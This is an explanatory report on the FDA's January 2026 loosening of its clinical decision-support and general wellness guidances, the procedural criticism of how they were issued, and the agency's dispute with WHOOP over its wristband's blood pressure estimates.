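# The FDA's January 2026 easing of oversight for AI wearables and clinical decision-support software

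## How US law decides which health products are medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that oversees drugs, medical devices and most food. On 6 January 2026 it revised two documents for companies on how it applies device law. One covers software that advises clinicians about patient care. The other covers low-risk wellness products, such as fitness watches and sleep apps. Both revisions widened the range of products that the agency does not actively regulate, including some that use artificial intelligence.

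Congress defines "medical device" by statute, and the FDA decides how to interpret that definition and where to focus its oversight. Neither of the January revisions changed a statute. Most of the confusion about them comes from confusing the statutory definition with the FDA's decisions about applying it.

### Intended use

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article "intended for use" in diagnosing a disease or other condition, or in curing, easing, treating or preventing a disease. An article also counts if its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body. Read literally, that last provision would cover dumbbells, which helps explain why the FDA needs a policy for products that few people want it to inspect.

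Whether a health product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines this as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it. Advertising also counts, according to *Wearable Technologies* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. A company therefore can't avoid device status just by adding a disclaimer if the other evidence points to a medical use.

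An app that tracks a person's sleep, work and exercise is not a medical device if the company advertises it as a way to manage stress, because that is a wellness claim. If the company changes the advertisement to say that the app "helps treat an anxiety disorder", the app becomes a medical device even though its code is the same, because the FDA lists that claim among those that fall outside wellness.

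The law also classifies each function of a product separately, so one product can be partly a device. In an example similar to one GAO uses, a smartwatch has software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and software that encourages its owner to walk more. The rhythm detector is a device function under FDA oversight, but the fitness coaching is not.

The company that makes a product initially decides whether it is a medical device. If the company concludes that it is not, it can sell the product without seeking the FDA's agreement. If the FDA disagrees, it can send a public warning letter, as it has to several makers of wearables.

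### What device status brings

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a maker must do before selling a device. For low- and moderate-risk devices (classes I and II), the usual route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with no suitable comparison can go through De Novo classification if its risk is low or moderate. High-risk devices (class III) need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the maker must supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

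Some class I and class II devices are exempt from 510(k) premarket notification and can go on sale without FDA review, but they are still regulated as medical devices. The FDA gives the example of external penile rigidity devices, which are exempt but still subject to special controls against tissue injury and infection.

Device makers have other duties before and after sale. They must register with the FDA, list their products, and follow federal labeling rules, which include giving adequate directions for use. They must also run a quality system for designing and manufacturing the device, under rules whose new version took effect on 2 February 2026. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could do so, they must report it to the FDA. For a consumer product, this reporting duty may matter as much as premarket review, because without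 it the agency would have no routine way to learn that the product is hurting people.

All this costs money, and GAO found that some wearable makers may decide FDA review is not worth the marginal marketing advantage. But Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, generally does not pay for wellness products, so a company that wants insurers to cover its wearable has a reason to seek device status.

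### The software that Congress took out

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the older statute and removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists all five. Three are essentially clerical: software for running a health care facility, keeping electronic patient records, and storing, transferring or displaying data. The other two are relevant to this report.

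Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, easing, preventing or treating any disease or condition. The stress-management app qualifies. So does a calorie counter for weight loss, as long as its maker doesn't claim it treats obesity.

Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives information or recommendations to help someone make a decision about care. The exclusion has four criteria, which the agency sets out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In plain words:

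1. The software does not take in or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

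Software must meet all four criteria to be what the FDA calls "Non-Device CDS". A program that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion even if it clearly explains its results, and a program that advises patients fails the third because patients are not health care professionals.

Congress did not define most of the words in these criteria. So far, the FDA has mostly been the one to decide how many glucose readings make a "pattern", whether a single answer counts as one of the "recommendations", and how much explanation a doctor needs to properly review the basis for a recommendation. Not everyone accepts its decisions. In a February 2026 report cited by GAO, the office of Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, argued that Congress had "explicitly carved out" many of these tools and left the agency authority over them only in limited circumstances.

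The FDA notes that clinicians' software matching the four criteria for exclusion is still a device if it meets the statutory test for class III. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also end the exclusion for a software function by finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. To do so, the Secretary must give notice, take comments and issue a final order.

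### Excluded, tolerated or regulated

There are two legal reasons the FDA might not enforce device requirements for a health product. One is that the product is not a device, so the requirements don't apply. The other is that the product is or might be a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements, which is called enforcement discretion. In that case the requirements still exist, and the agency could start enforcing them. The FDA actively regulates all other products that meet the definition of a device, with the duties described above.

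The sleep-and-exercise app can fall into any of the three categories, depending on how it is advertised. If it is advertised for managing stress, the statute excludes it from the definition of a device, but if it is advertised for treating an anxiety disorder, it is a device and the wellness policy doesn't cover it. The middle category includes a claim that the FDA accepts almost word for word, that tracking these habits as part of a healthy lifestyle "may help living well with anxiety". Because this claim refers to a disease, the exclusion for software unrelated to disease may not cover the app, but the FDA still chooses not to regulate it as a device.

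The FDA's general wellness policy has two conditions. The maker must intend the product only for general wellness, and the product must present a low risk to its users and to other people. Claims that mention a disease qualify only if it is generally accepted that healthy habits help with that disease, as they do with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure. Products that pierce the skin or sit inside the body do not count as low risk. A laser sold to rejuvenate the skin and boost its user's confidence makes only wellness claims, but it fails the risk condition because lasers can burn skin and eyes.

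The FDA does not intend to examine whether products that meet both conditions are devices. So for many wellness products on sale, nobody in government has decided, or plans to decide, whether they are legally devices. The agency also states that a product's inclusion under the policy does not mean anyone has shown it to be safe or effective.

Hardware and software do not stand equally here. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, sets out the difference in a small table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). In slightly simplified wording it runs:

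| What the low-risk product is for | Software | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| General health or a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to disease | Not a device, by statute | Enforcement discretion |
| The role of a healthy lifestyle in reducing the risk or impact of certain chronic diseases | Enforcement discretion | Enforcement discretion |

Only one of the four categories rests on an act of Congress. Section 520(o) removes "software functions" from the definition of a medical device, but it does not exclude hardware such as a wristband, a ring or the optical sensor inside it. A company that sells a fitness app and a matching wristband may therefore have a statutory exclusion for the app but rely on the FDA's continued choice not to regulate the wristband.

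The table's right-hand column slightly oversimplifies. Some hardware was never a device, because its maker doesn't intend it for any purpose in the definition. The FDA gives the example of activity monitors whose makers don't market them for a medical purpose. For these products, the wellness policy mainly offers reassurance, since device requirements never applied to them. The table is most useful for borderline hardware, such as a wristband that reports a number doctors also use.

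The FDA also uses enforcement discretion for products that are clearly medical devices. In July 2026 it named Dexcom, which makes continuous glucose monitors, as the first participant in a digital health pilot. The opening summary of *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) described the selected devices as "exempt from certain premarket requirements" while their makers collect real-world data through Medicare. That is a fair account of the practical effect, but the arrangement is legally weaker than the exemptions that cover whole types of class I and class II device. The Congressional Research Service describes the pilot as operating under enforcement discretion, so the selected products remain devices and the FDA is choosing not to enforce those requirements while it gathers data on the products' benefits and risks.

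### What a guidance document can and cannot do

Both documents that the FDA revised in January are guidances, which explain how the agency currently interprets the law and plans to apply it. According to the same notice on the opening pages of each, the guidance creates no rights for anyone and does not bind the FDA or the public, and a company may take a different approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. A company that thinks its software meets the four criteria can therefore sell it even if the guidance indicates that it does not, but the company risks a dispute with the agency.

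This flexibility can also hurt companies that favor a guidance, because the FDA can revise or withdraw it quickly and without going to Congress. The agency reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January 2026, 23 days after the first version, to delete a reference to time-critical decisions that did not match the rest of the text. That was a minor correction, and a policy reversal would normally take longer. GAO warns, however, that the agency's exercise of enforcement discretion "is subject to change" and that such changes can have far-reaching consequences.

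Some members of Congress want to make the January policy harder to undo. In April 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on several health proposals, including Representative Troy Balderson's discussion draft of the *Digital Health Screeners Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would rewrite the third criterion to cover a single recommendation "where only one option is clinically appropriate" and extend the healthy-lifestyle exclusion from software to hardware. This suggests that the existing exclusions do not clearly cover these products. The draft would not change the bottom row of the table, because the healthy-lifestyle exclusion would apply only to products unrelated to disease.

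The January documents replaced two earlier ones. In the wellness guidance of 27 September 2019, the FDA already left low-risk wellness products alone, but it did not spell out when wearables that estimate something like blood pressure or blood glucose could count as low-risk wellness products. In the decision-support guidance of September 2022, issued after drafts in 2017 and 2019, the agency read the third criterion narrowly, so software that gave a clinician one specific diagnosis or treatment, or that supported a time-critical decision, failed it and was a device.

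## The announcement of January 2026

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced the two revised guidances on Tuesday 6 January 2026 at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), a technology trade fair in Las Vegas. The same day he posted a video about them on X and gave an interview to Fox Business. Both documents were final, so companies could rely on them immediately.

### What Makary said the changes were for

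Makary presented the revisions mainly as help for companies unsure what the FDA required. In the X video, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*, he said the agency needed to "adapt with the times" so that developers would know what it wanted. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes him as adding that "investors want predictability".

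Under the old policy, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly, so software that produced risk scores or single recommendations fell under its oversight. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Makary also said at CES that this had "forced" developers to "build dumber software". That is plausible, because a company that could show a doctor the single best option had a legal reason to show a list instead.

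He also predicted that the revision would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which is harder to judge. Share prices moved only a little that day, by amounts that ordinary trading can produce. Singh reported for Reuters that Abbott, Medtronic and Dexcom, which make continuous glucose monitors, closed between 1% and 4% higher, and the smartwatch maker Garmin nearly 3% higher.

Makary described a looser policy than the FDA had written. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* quotes him as saying that companies "simply providing information" can do so "without FDA regulation", and he applied the same principle to ChatGPT. He said the "only stipulation" concerned claims to be medical grade. But under the wellness guidance, a wristband whose maker never calls it medical grade is still outside the policy if its app tells users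 to change their medication or shows a clinical-looking blood pressure figure that nobody has validated.

When Fox Business asked whether such wearables are accurate, Makary said the market should decide. The FDA did make validation a condition for values that "mimic those used clinically", but Ropes & Gray points out that the agency did not define which values these are or what the validation should look like.

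One of Makary's CES examples, an AI tool that helps doctors with colonoscopy images, went beyond either document. He said that if a doctor finds the tool useful, "we're not going to stop you from using it". But software that analyzes medical images is a device regardless of how useful doctors find it. Ropes & Gray found the remark difficult to reconcile with the guidance, and thought it might hint at further guidance or at where the FDA would focus its enforcement. Makary did say that AI needs regulatory review if it triggers treatment automatically, for example by changing a ventilator's settings without a physician.

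A company that relied on the colonoscopy remark would be taking a risk. The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes speeches and media interviews from the definition of guidance and bars the agency from using them to introduce new regulatory expectations to the public.

MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that Makary spoke in the video of "an AI revolution" and said the two guidances would promote innovation with AI. Yet neither guidance expressly changes how the FDA treats AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). For decision-support software, the agency still asks whether a clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, whatever technique produced it. AI products benefit because many are wearables or decision-support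 tools, and the FDA now oversees fewer of those.

### Final guidance without a draft

FDA rules divide guidances into two levels. Level 1 includes first interpretations of a law, changes in policy "of more than a minor nature", and documents on complex scientific or highly controversial issues. The agency normally publishes a Level 1 guidance as a draft, announces it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), invites comments and reviews them before issuing a final version. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes. The FDA can post a Level 2 document online and apply it at once, taking comments afterwards.

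The agency can also skip the draft of a Level 1 guidance if it determines that prior public participation is "not feasible or appropriate". It must still announce the guidance in the Federal Register and invite comments when it publishes it. The FDA used this exception during the COVID-19 pandemic to issue guidance faster. The drug companies' trade association, PhRMA, later called the pandemic's circumstances "extraordinary" and urged the agency to keep publishing drafts first, according to RAPS's *Industry advises FDA not to issue more guidances*.

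The FDA published no drafts of the January revisions. According to Ropes & Gray, it also gave no prior notice of them, and they were not on the device center's 2026 guidance agenda. But for the earlier versions, the agency had published a draft of the original wellness policy in 2015 and the two drafts of the decision-support policy.

*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who specialize in FDA matters, called the lack of public comment "unusual" because the changes were more than minor. (CDRH is the FDA's device center.) According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, skipping the draft suggests that the FDA classed the revisions as Level 2, the category for minor changes, but their size and Makary's own publicity suggest Level 1. If they are Level 1, the agency should first have determined that public comment was not feasible or appropriate, and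 the firm saw no indication that it had. An opponent might therefore challenge the guidances under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions. Companies that paid for FDA clearance and now face rivals without it would have an obvious motive to do so.

Arnold & Porter also raise the possibility that the FDA followed the right procedure and that the changes were less important than the fanfare implied. This is easier to defend for the decision-support guidance. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the document keeps many existing policies and is not "a fundamental deregulatory shift". However, the FDA had specifically rejected single recommendations in 2022 and now tolerates some of them.

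The wellness revision is more significant. In July 2025 the FDA warned the wristband maker WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device, but six months later the agency listed a very similar product as an example of general wellness.

Anyone can comment on either document at any time, but the FDA warns in both that it may not act on comments until it next revises the text. The previous wellness guidance remained in place for more than six years.

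Some companies may not have needed a comment period to give the FDA their views. Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, which runs CES, told Fierce Healthcare that the FDA had been engaging with health technology companies, advocacy groups and associations even more than under past administrations. Such meetings are useful to those who get them, but a formal comment period is open to everyone, and the FDA has to review the comments and make them public.

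### One guidance withdrawn and more changes promised

In the same week, the FDA withdrew a third document, a 2017 guidance on how to assess whether software as a medical device works for its intended clinical purpose (its "clinical evaluation"). Sources disagree about the date of the withdrawal. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) gives 6 January, the day of the other changes. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) and *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement* (Fitzgerald, 2026), from the regulatory consultants Emergo, give 7 January. The later date is more likely because both of these sources distinguish the withdrawal from the revised guidances, which they date to 6 January.

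The withdrawn guidance had adopted principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Akin Gump writes that these principles informed the FDA's approach but did not change what companies had to submit, and that the agency gave no reason for withdrawing the guidance.

The practical effect looks small. The FDA's decision-support guidance, reissued on 29 January, still lists the forum's document on clinical evaluation among the "existing policies" with which the agency intends to be consistent. The agency may still accept the principles and have dropped only its own edition of them, or the footnote may be out of date.

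At CES, Makary promised larger changes, saying the FDA was working on "a new regulatory framework for AI". According to Ropes & Gray's summary of his plan, the agency would deregulate low-risk products, rely more on monitoring products after sale, and write guidance that anticipates future AI products. But makers of unregulated products don't have to report injuries, so unless the agency finds another source of data, closer monitoring will mostly cover the products it still regulates.

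Makary also said at CES that he would cut the number of digital health guidances "by about 50% or more", according to Ropes & Gray. MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what’s next* reports that he counted 27 such documents. He did not say which guidances would go, according to Arnold & Porter.

The FDA could cut the number of guidances without reducing regulation, for example by merging several documents and keeping their contents. Some cuts could even leave companies worse off. Without the wellness policy, many wristband makers would lose the written assurance they now rely on.

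The device center's published agenda for 2026 was more modest. It included a new draft of the FDA's policy on device software and mobile medical apps, which Ropes & Gray thought might incorporate some of Makary's ideas.

### Deregulation and the push for wearables

President Trump's administration had been promising to remove obstacles to AI since its first week. Arnold & Porter connect the January guidances to two White House documents from 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (23 January) and *America's AI Action Plan* (July). They also see a financial motive in the administration's hope that real-time health monitoring will help it find savings in government health programs.

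Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, has called for everyone in the United States to use a wearable, according to MedTech Dive, and his "Make America Healthy Again" program emphasizes preventing chronic disease. After the announcement, he wrote on X that wearables for general wellness "have, for too long, been tied up in red tape" and that they could help people avoid "expensive interventions and chronic disease". The FDA's wellness policy does not require proof of such benefits.

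The FDA's device center had not clearly shared this enthusiasm. Epstein Becker Green's *Stranger Things* calls the two updates "surprising" because the agency's enforcement in 2025 had led many experts to expect continued tension with technology companies. Gonzalez and Newberger noted that the commissioner had announced the changes himself, which they took as a sign that the administration was paying more attention to digital health and that someone wanted the center's approach to match the administration's aims.

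### Who has led the FDA since

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, four months after appearing at CES. Kyle Diamantas, an attorney, became acting commissioner. The White House nominated Heidi Overton for the permanent post but withdrew her nomination on 17 November. AP's *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to doubts among Senate Republicans.

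On 30 November Kennedy named Sara Brenner, a preventive medicine physician, the next acting commissioner. She had briefly held the post in 2025. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, sees little chance that the Senate will confirm a permanent commissioner before Trump's term ends.

These changes matter because the January policies rest on guidance, which a new commissioner can revise without Congress and, as Makary showed, without warning. In principle, a major tightening would be a Level 1 change, which requires a draft and a comment period, but the same rule applied to a major loosening and did not delay Makary.

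FDA employees may depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification" and a supervisor's agreement, so staff could not drop the January policies just because Makary had left. Brenner also has little obvious reason to reverse them. She knows the subject from the device center, where she was associate director for medical affairs and chief medical officer for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Kennedy, who publicly praised the wearables policy, chose her.

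Makary's other plans, the AI framework and the halving of the digital health guidances, were only spoken promises in January, and nothing obliges his successors to keep them.

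## The WHOOP wristband's blood pressure estimates

WHOOP is a Boston company that sells a screenless fitness wristband by subscription. In May 2025 it launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. The FDA told WHOOP that the feature was an unauthorized medical device, and WHOOP refused to remove it. The dispute lasted until June 2026, and the FDA changed its wellness policy partway through.

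### How the feature works

WHOOP's wristband estimates blood pressure without the inflatable arm cuff that an ordinary monitor uses. It relies on photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a sensor shines light into the skin and records how the returning light changes with each pulse of blood. According to WHOOP, a model combines the shape of those pulses during sleep with heart rate, other recovery measures and demographic factors to estimate systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and diastolic pressure (between beats). WHOOP chose to measure during sleep because movement, stress and caffeine interfere least then.

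The user sees one estimate a day, as a range with a midpoint, and can view trends over up to six months. The feature comes only with the top membership, which starts at $359 a year.

To turn on the blood pressure feature, the user must first enter a reading from an ordinary cuff. WHOOP originally asked for one reading, but a later version of its *Blood Pressure Insights* page asks for three. This calibration makes accuracy harder to judge, because many people's blood pressure changes little from one morning to the next and an app could come fairly close just by repeating the number they entered. One member of WHOOP's online forum reported entering made-up readings and getting back estimates within about 10 points of them each day. This is a single complaint, but it illustrates the right test of accuracy, which is whether the estimates follow real changes in blood pressure after calibration.

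WHOOP says it trained and validated the model on over 32,000 sleep sessions from more than 11,000 users, and compared the estimates with cuff readings taken shortly after waking. The sample is large but averages only about three nights per user, which is little data for checking whether the model can track changes in one person's blood pressure. WHOOP's description omits the typical error and the number of users it set aside for testing.

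### The FDA's warning letter

Officials from the FDA's device center met WHOOP twice in May 2025, and in June the company wrote to explain why it thought the feature was not a device. The officials disagreed, and the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, called the feature "adulterated" and "misbranded". These are legal terms for selling a device without premarket approval or 510(k) notification, and they do not mean that anyone had found a defect.

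The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension (high blood pressure) and hypotension (low blood pressure). On this view, a company that sells such an estimate intends it for diagnosis, regardless of its disclaimers. The agency added that it had already cleared blood pressure monitors with no mention of diagnosing hypertension on their labels. It also dismissed the difference between WHOOP's daily range and a real-time reading.

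The rest of the evidence was specific to WHOOP. The app displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and told users that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". The FDA also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and took this as proof that the disclaimers did not work.

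The FDA did not accept that the feature was low-risk either. A person with hypertension who gets falsely low readings at home may think his blood pressure is normal. If his doctor then gets a high reading, she may attribute it to "white coat" hypertension, a rise that happens only in the clinic. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so he may have no other warning before a stroke or heart attack.

The agency gave WHOOP fifteen business days to reply and warned that it could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines.

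### WHOOP's refusal

WHOOP answered publicly that Blood Pressure Insights was "a wellness feature, not a medical device". It compared the feature to respiratory rate and heart rate variability, which wearables commonly report without FDA clearance. WHOOP's *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* relied on the healthy-lifestyle exclusion in the Cures Act and pointed out that members see disclaimers at sign-up and in the app. WHOOP knew the FDA clearance process well because it had obtained 510(k) clearance for its electrocardiogram (ECG) feature.

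In a blunter formal reply on 4 August, WHOOP told the FDA that regulating the product was "not within the FDA's authority" and that the company did not intend to remove it, according to Android Central's *Whoop stands firm against FDA pressure over Blood Pressure insights tool*. The Boston Globe's *Whoop fights FDA over regulation of blood pressure tool* (2025) reports that WHOOP also argued that the FDA was acting against Kennedy's stated policy of "clearing away regulatory barriers so innovation can thrive".

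Companies rarely refuse like this. Chris Robertson, who teaches FDA law at Boston University, told the Globe that WHOOP was "playing with fire". His colleague Frances Miller recalled that the genetic testing company 23andMe received a similar letter in 2013 and eventually gave in. But she was unsure that WHOOP would lose, because the FDA had undergone large cuts and Kennedy was promoting wearables.

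On 16 September, the FDA extended its position to all brands. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), it told the public to avoid unauthorized blood pressure features on smartwatches and smart rings, and stated that such products fell outside its wellness policy.

### Who had the better argument

The "inherent association" test is too broad because it would turn many ordinary wellness products into medical devices. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) gives the example of oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. The FDA had set up separate product codes for oximeters sold for wellness or for sport and aviation, while the same sensor sold for hospital use needs 510(k) clearance. Low blood oxygen can be a sign of disease, and a wrong reading can do harm, yet the agency had treated oximeters according to their makers' claims.

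In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026) makes a similar point with bathroom scales. Doctors use weight to diagnose obesity, but anyone can buy a scale that the FDA has never reviewed.

The scales are a weaker comparison than the oximeters. The federal rule on patient scales, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Stand-on patient scale*, covers only scales "intended for medical purposes", so it can exclude bathroom scales. The blood pressure rule, in the eCFR's *Noninvasive blood pressure measurement system*, has no such phrase and covers any device that uses sensors on the surface of the body to provide a signal from which blood pressure can be derived. A wrong weight is also less likely than a wrong blood pressure reading to hide a dangerous disease.

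Still, the missing phrase doesn't show that the FDA was right. These rules apply only to products that are already devices, and the FDA and WHOOP disagreed about whether WHOOP's feature was one.

But WHOOP's marketing undercut its disclaimers. Its new band was called the WHOOP MG, short for "medical grade" according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Karow adds that WHOOP sold the blood pressure feature only in its highest tier, bundled with features the FDA had cleared as medical devices. She found this the most damaging part of the dispute.

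The FDA's point about users had some basis. On WHOOP's forum, a member taking medication for high blood pressure wrote that they had hoped the band would reduce the need for manual readings. This is close to the FDA's scenario, although the member was disappointed with the product and may not have relied on it. A few posts can't show how common such use was, and as Karow complains, the FDA gave no details about the scale of its own evidence.

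Karow is also right that the FDA read WHOOP's wording uncharitably. "Higher" blood pressure can mean higher than the user's own baseline, whereas "high blood pressure" is a medical condition. WHOOP wrote that higher blood pressure may be a sign of poor sleep, but the FDA took this to imply that high blood pressure may cause poor sleep.

WHOOP's claim that the FDA "has not questioned" the accuracy of its blood pressure estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. The FDA objected that WHOOP had not submitted the feature for review, which is when the agency would have examined its accuracy.

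The FDA had a good case against WHOOP's gauge and advertising, but a poor one against blood pressure estimates in general. The distinction mattered because WHOOP could change its gauge and advertising, but no redesign would have stopped blood pressure from being associated with hypertension.

### What the 2026 guidance allows

In the wellness guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA gave up the general argument. The FDA now "may consider" a product with a non-invasive sensor to be a general wellness product even if it estimates blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The maker must intend these outputs solely for wellness, and the product must meet six conditions. In slightly simplified wording:

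1. It is non-invasive and not implanted.
2. It does not involve a technology that may put people at risk without specific regulatory controls.
3. Its maker does not intend it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease or condition.
4. Its maker does not intend it to substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized.
5. Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management.
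6. It does not include values that "mimic those used clinically", unless there is validation that they reflect those values.

A product that meets these conditions can show values, ranges, baselines and trends, and can relate them to things like sleep, stress and recovery.

The FDA also lists five features that disqualify a product, whether they appear in its labeling, advertising, user interface or functions:

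- references to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds;
- alerts or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action;
- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management;
- claims that the product is clinically accurate, medical grade, or equivalent to or a substitute for an authorized device;
- statements that it is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease.

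The ban on naming diseases is hard to reconcile with the disease-related claims that the FDA still accepts, for example that physical activity "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". Read literally, the ban would even prohibit a disclaimer that the product cannot diagnose hypertension. The FDA probably means the ban to apply only to sensor products, since it follows the conditions for sensors, and probably does not mean to prohibit disclaimers.

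A wellness product can notify a user that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when readings fall outside ranges appropriate for wellness use. The notification may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic, or include a clinical threshold, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. It also cannot be part of ongoing alerts for managing a disease. So an app could probably display the message "Your recent readings are outside our wellness range, and you may want to talk to a health professional," but it could not describe the user's blood pressure as abnormally high.

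Covington asks how a company can flag a reading without implying that it is abnormal, and how it should define the wellness range. The obvious boundaries for blood pressure are the clinical ones, which the notification may not include. If a company sets wider boundaries to be safe, some people with hypertension will get no notification.

Example 7 in the guidance resembles WHOOP's band: a wrist-worn product for assessing activity and recovery. It reports hours slept, sleep quality, pulse rate and blood pressure, the last two from an optical sensor. The FDA considers it a low-risk wellness product if it has "validated values for blood pressure" and no claim about it implies medical use.

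In this example the FDA also states that the technology poses no safety risk that would call for specific regulatory controls. Six months earlier it had told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function". In the guidance, the FDA does not explain the change or mention the warning letter or the safety warning of September 2025. A falsely low reading can reassure a person with hypertension even if the company advertises the estimate as a measure of recovery. The validation requirement is the main new protection against this.

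That protection may be weak. The FDA gives two examples of validation, testing by the manufacturer and peer-reviewed clinical literature, but sets no accuracy threshold. It also doesn't specify how many people a company must test, whether any of them should have hypertension, or how long the estimates must stay accurate after calibration. The guidance doesn't require the company to publish its results or send them to the FDA. A company that tested its wristband on thirty healthy employees could argue that it had complied.

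Covington also points out that a company needs validated values but may not claim clinical accuracy, so it will struggle to tell buyers that its product is well tested without breaking the rules. Buyers may then be unable to distinguish a carefully validated wristband from a poor one.

### Applying the conditions to WHOOP

WHOOP's feature clearly meets the first two conditions, because it only shines light into the skin and the FDA accepts the same technology in its own example.

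It is less clear whether WHOOP intends the feature for use with a disease. The company has always denied it. But its article *Blood Pressure Insights for Performance, Sleep, and Recovery*, written before the dispute ended, linked elevated blood pressure to declines in memory and high blood pressure to lower exercise capacity. It presented these links as reasons to track blood pressure every day. The FDA could see this as general education or as an invitation to monitor a disease.

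WHOOP probably meets the conditions on substitution and clinical action. It tells members that the feature is no substitute for clinical-grade monitors and that they should never delay or change medical care because of it.

WHOOP says in its article that it tested the feature internally but that the feature "has not been independently validated". Internal testing may well be enough, since the FDA accepts manufacturer testing, but outsiders have little basis for judging how good WHOOP's testing was.

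The disqualifying features were a bigger problem. The article listed the blood pressure feature among the "medical-grade health and performance insights" it promised, a claim that the guidance rules out almost word for word. Karow reported in January 2026 that WHOOP had removed such language about the feature, but it had evidently missed some. The gauge was also risky because, if its colors changed at the cutoffs that doctors use, it was showing diagnostic thresholds, even without calling them that.

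The product that WHOOP launched in May 2025 would therefore probably have failed the new test too, because of how WHOOP presented the readings.

### The closeout letter

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026, more than five months after it issued the guidance. Angela Krueger, who had signed the warning letter, also signed the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026). She based the decision on WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labeling, and on the new guidance. She wrote that the FDA "does not intend to enforce" device requirements for the product "as modified".

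She did not describe the changes. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included adjusting the "dial boundaries" so that nobody would think the feature was classifying blood pressure clinically. Android Authority's *FDA finally backs down with its blood pressure complaints against this wearable*, citing Bloomberg, reports that WHOOP was also removing labels that marked readings as normal or elevated. The company told Fierce Biotech that the changes were "purely visual".

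If so, the estimates are no more accurate than before. Removing the labels may still help a little, because a falsely low reading is more reassuring when the app labels it "normal". But users who know the normal range can make the comparison without the label.

WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, celebrated the outcome on LinkedIn, writing that the company had "believed in the strength of science" (quoted in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*). The closeout letter contains nothing about the science. Still, WHOOP's gamble succeeded. It kept the feature on sale for the eleven months that the warning letter was open. In March 2026, before the FDA had closed the case, a funding round valued the company at $10.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion in 2021.

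The letter covers only this version of this feature. It does not settle whether the feature is legally a device, so WHOOP's claim that the FDA had no authority over it remains untested. The letter also does not resolve the class action that a customer filed against WHOOP in November 2025.

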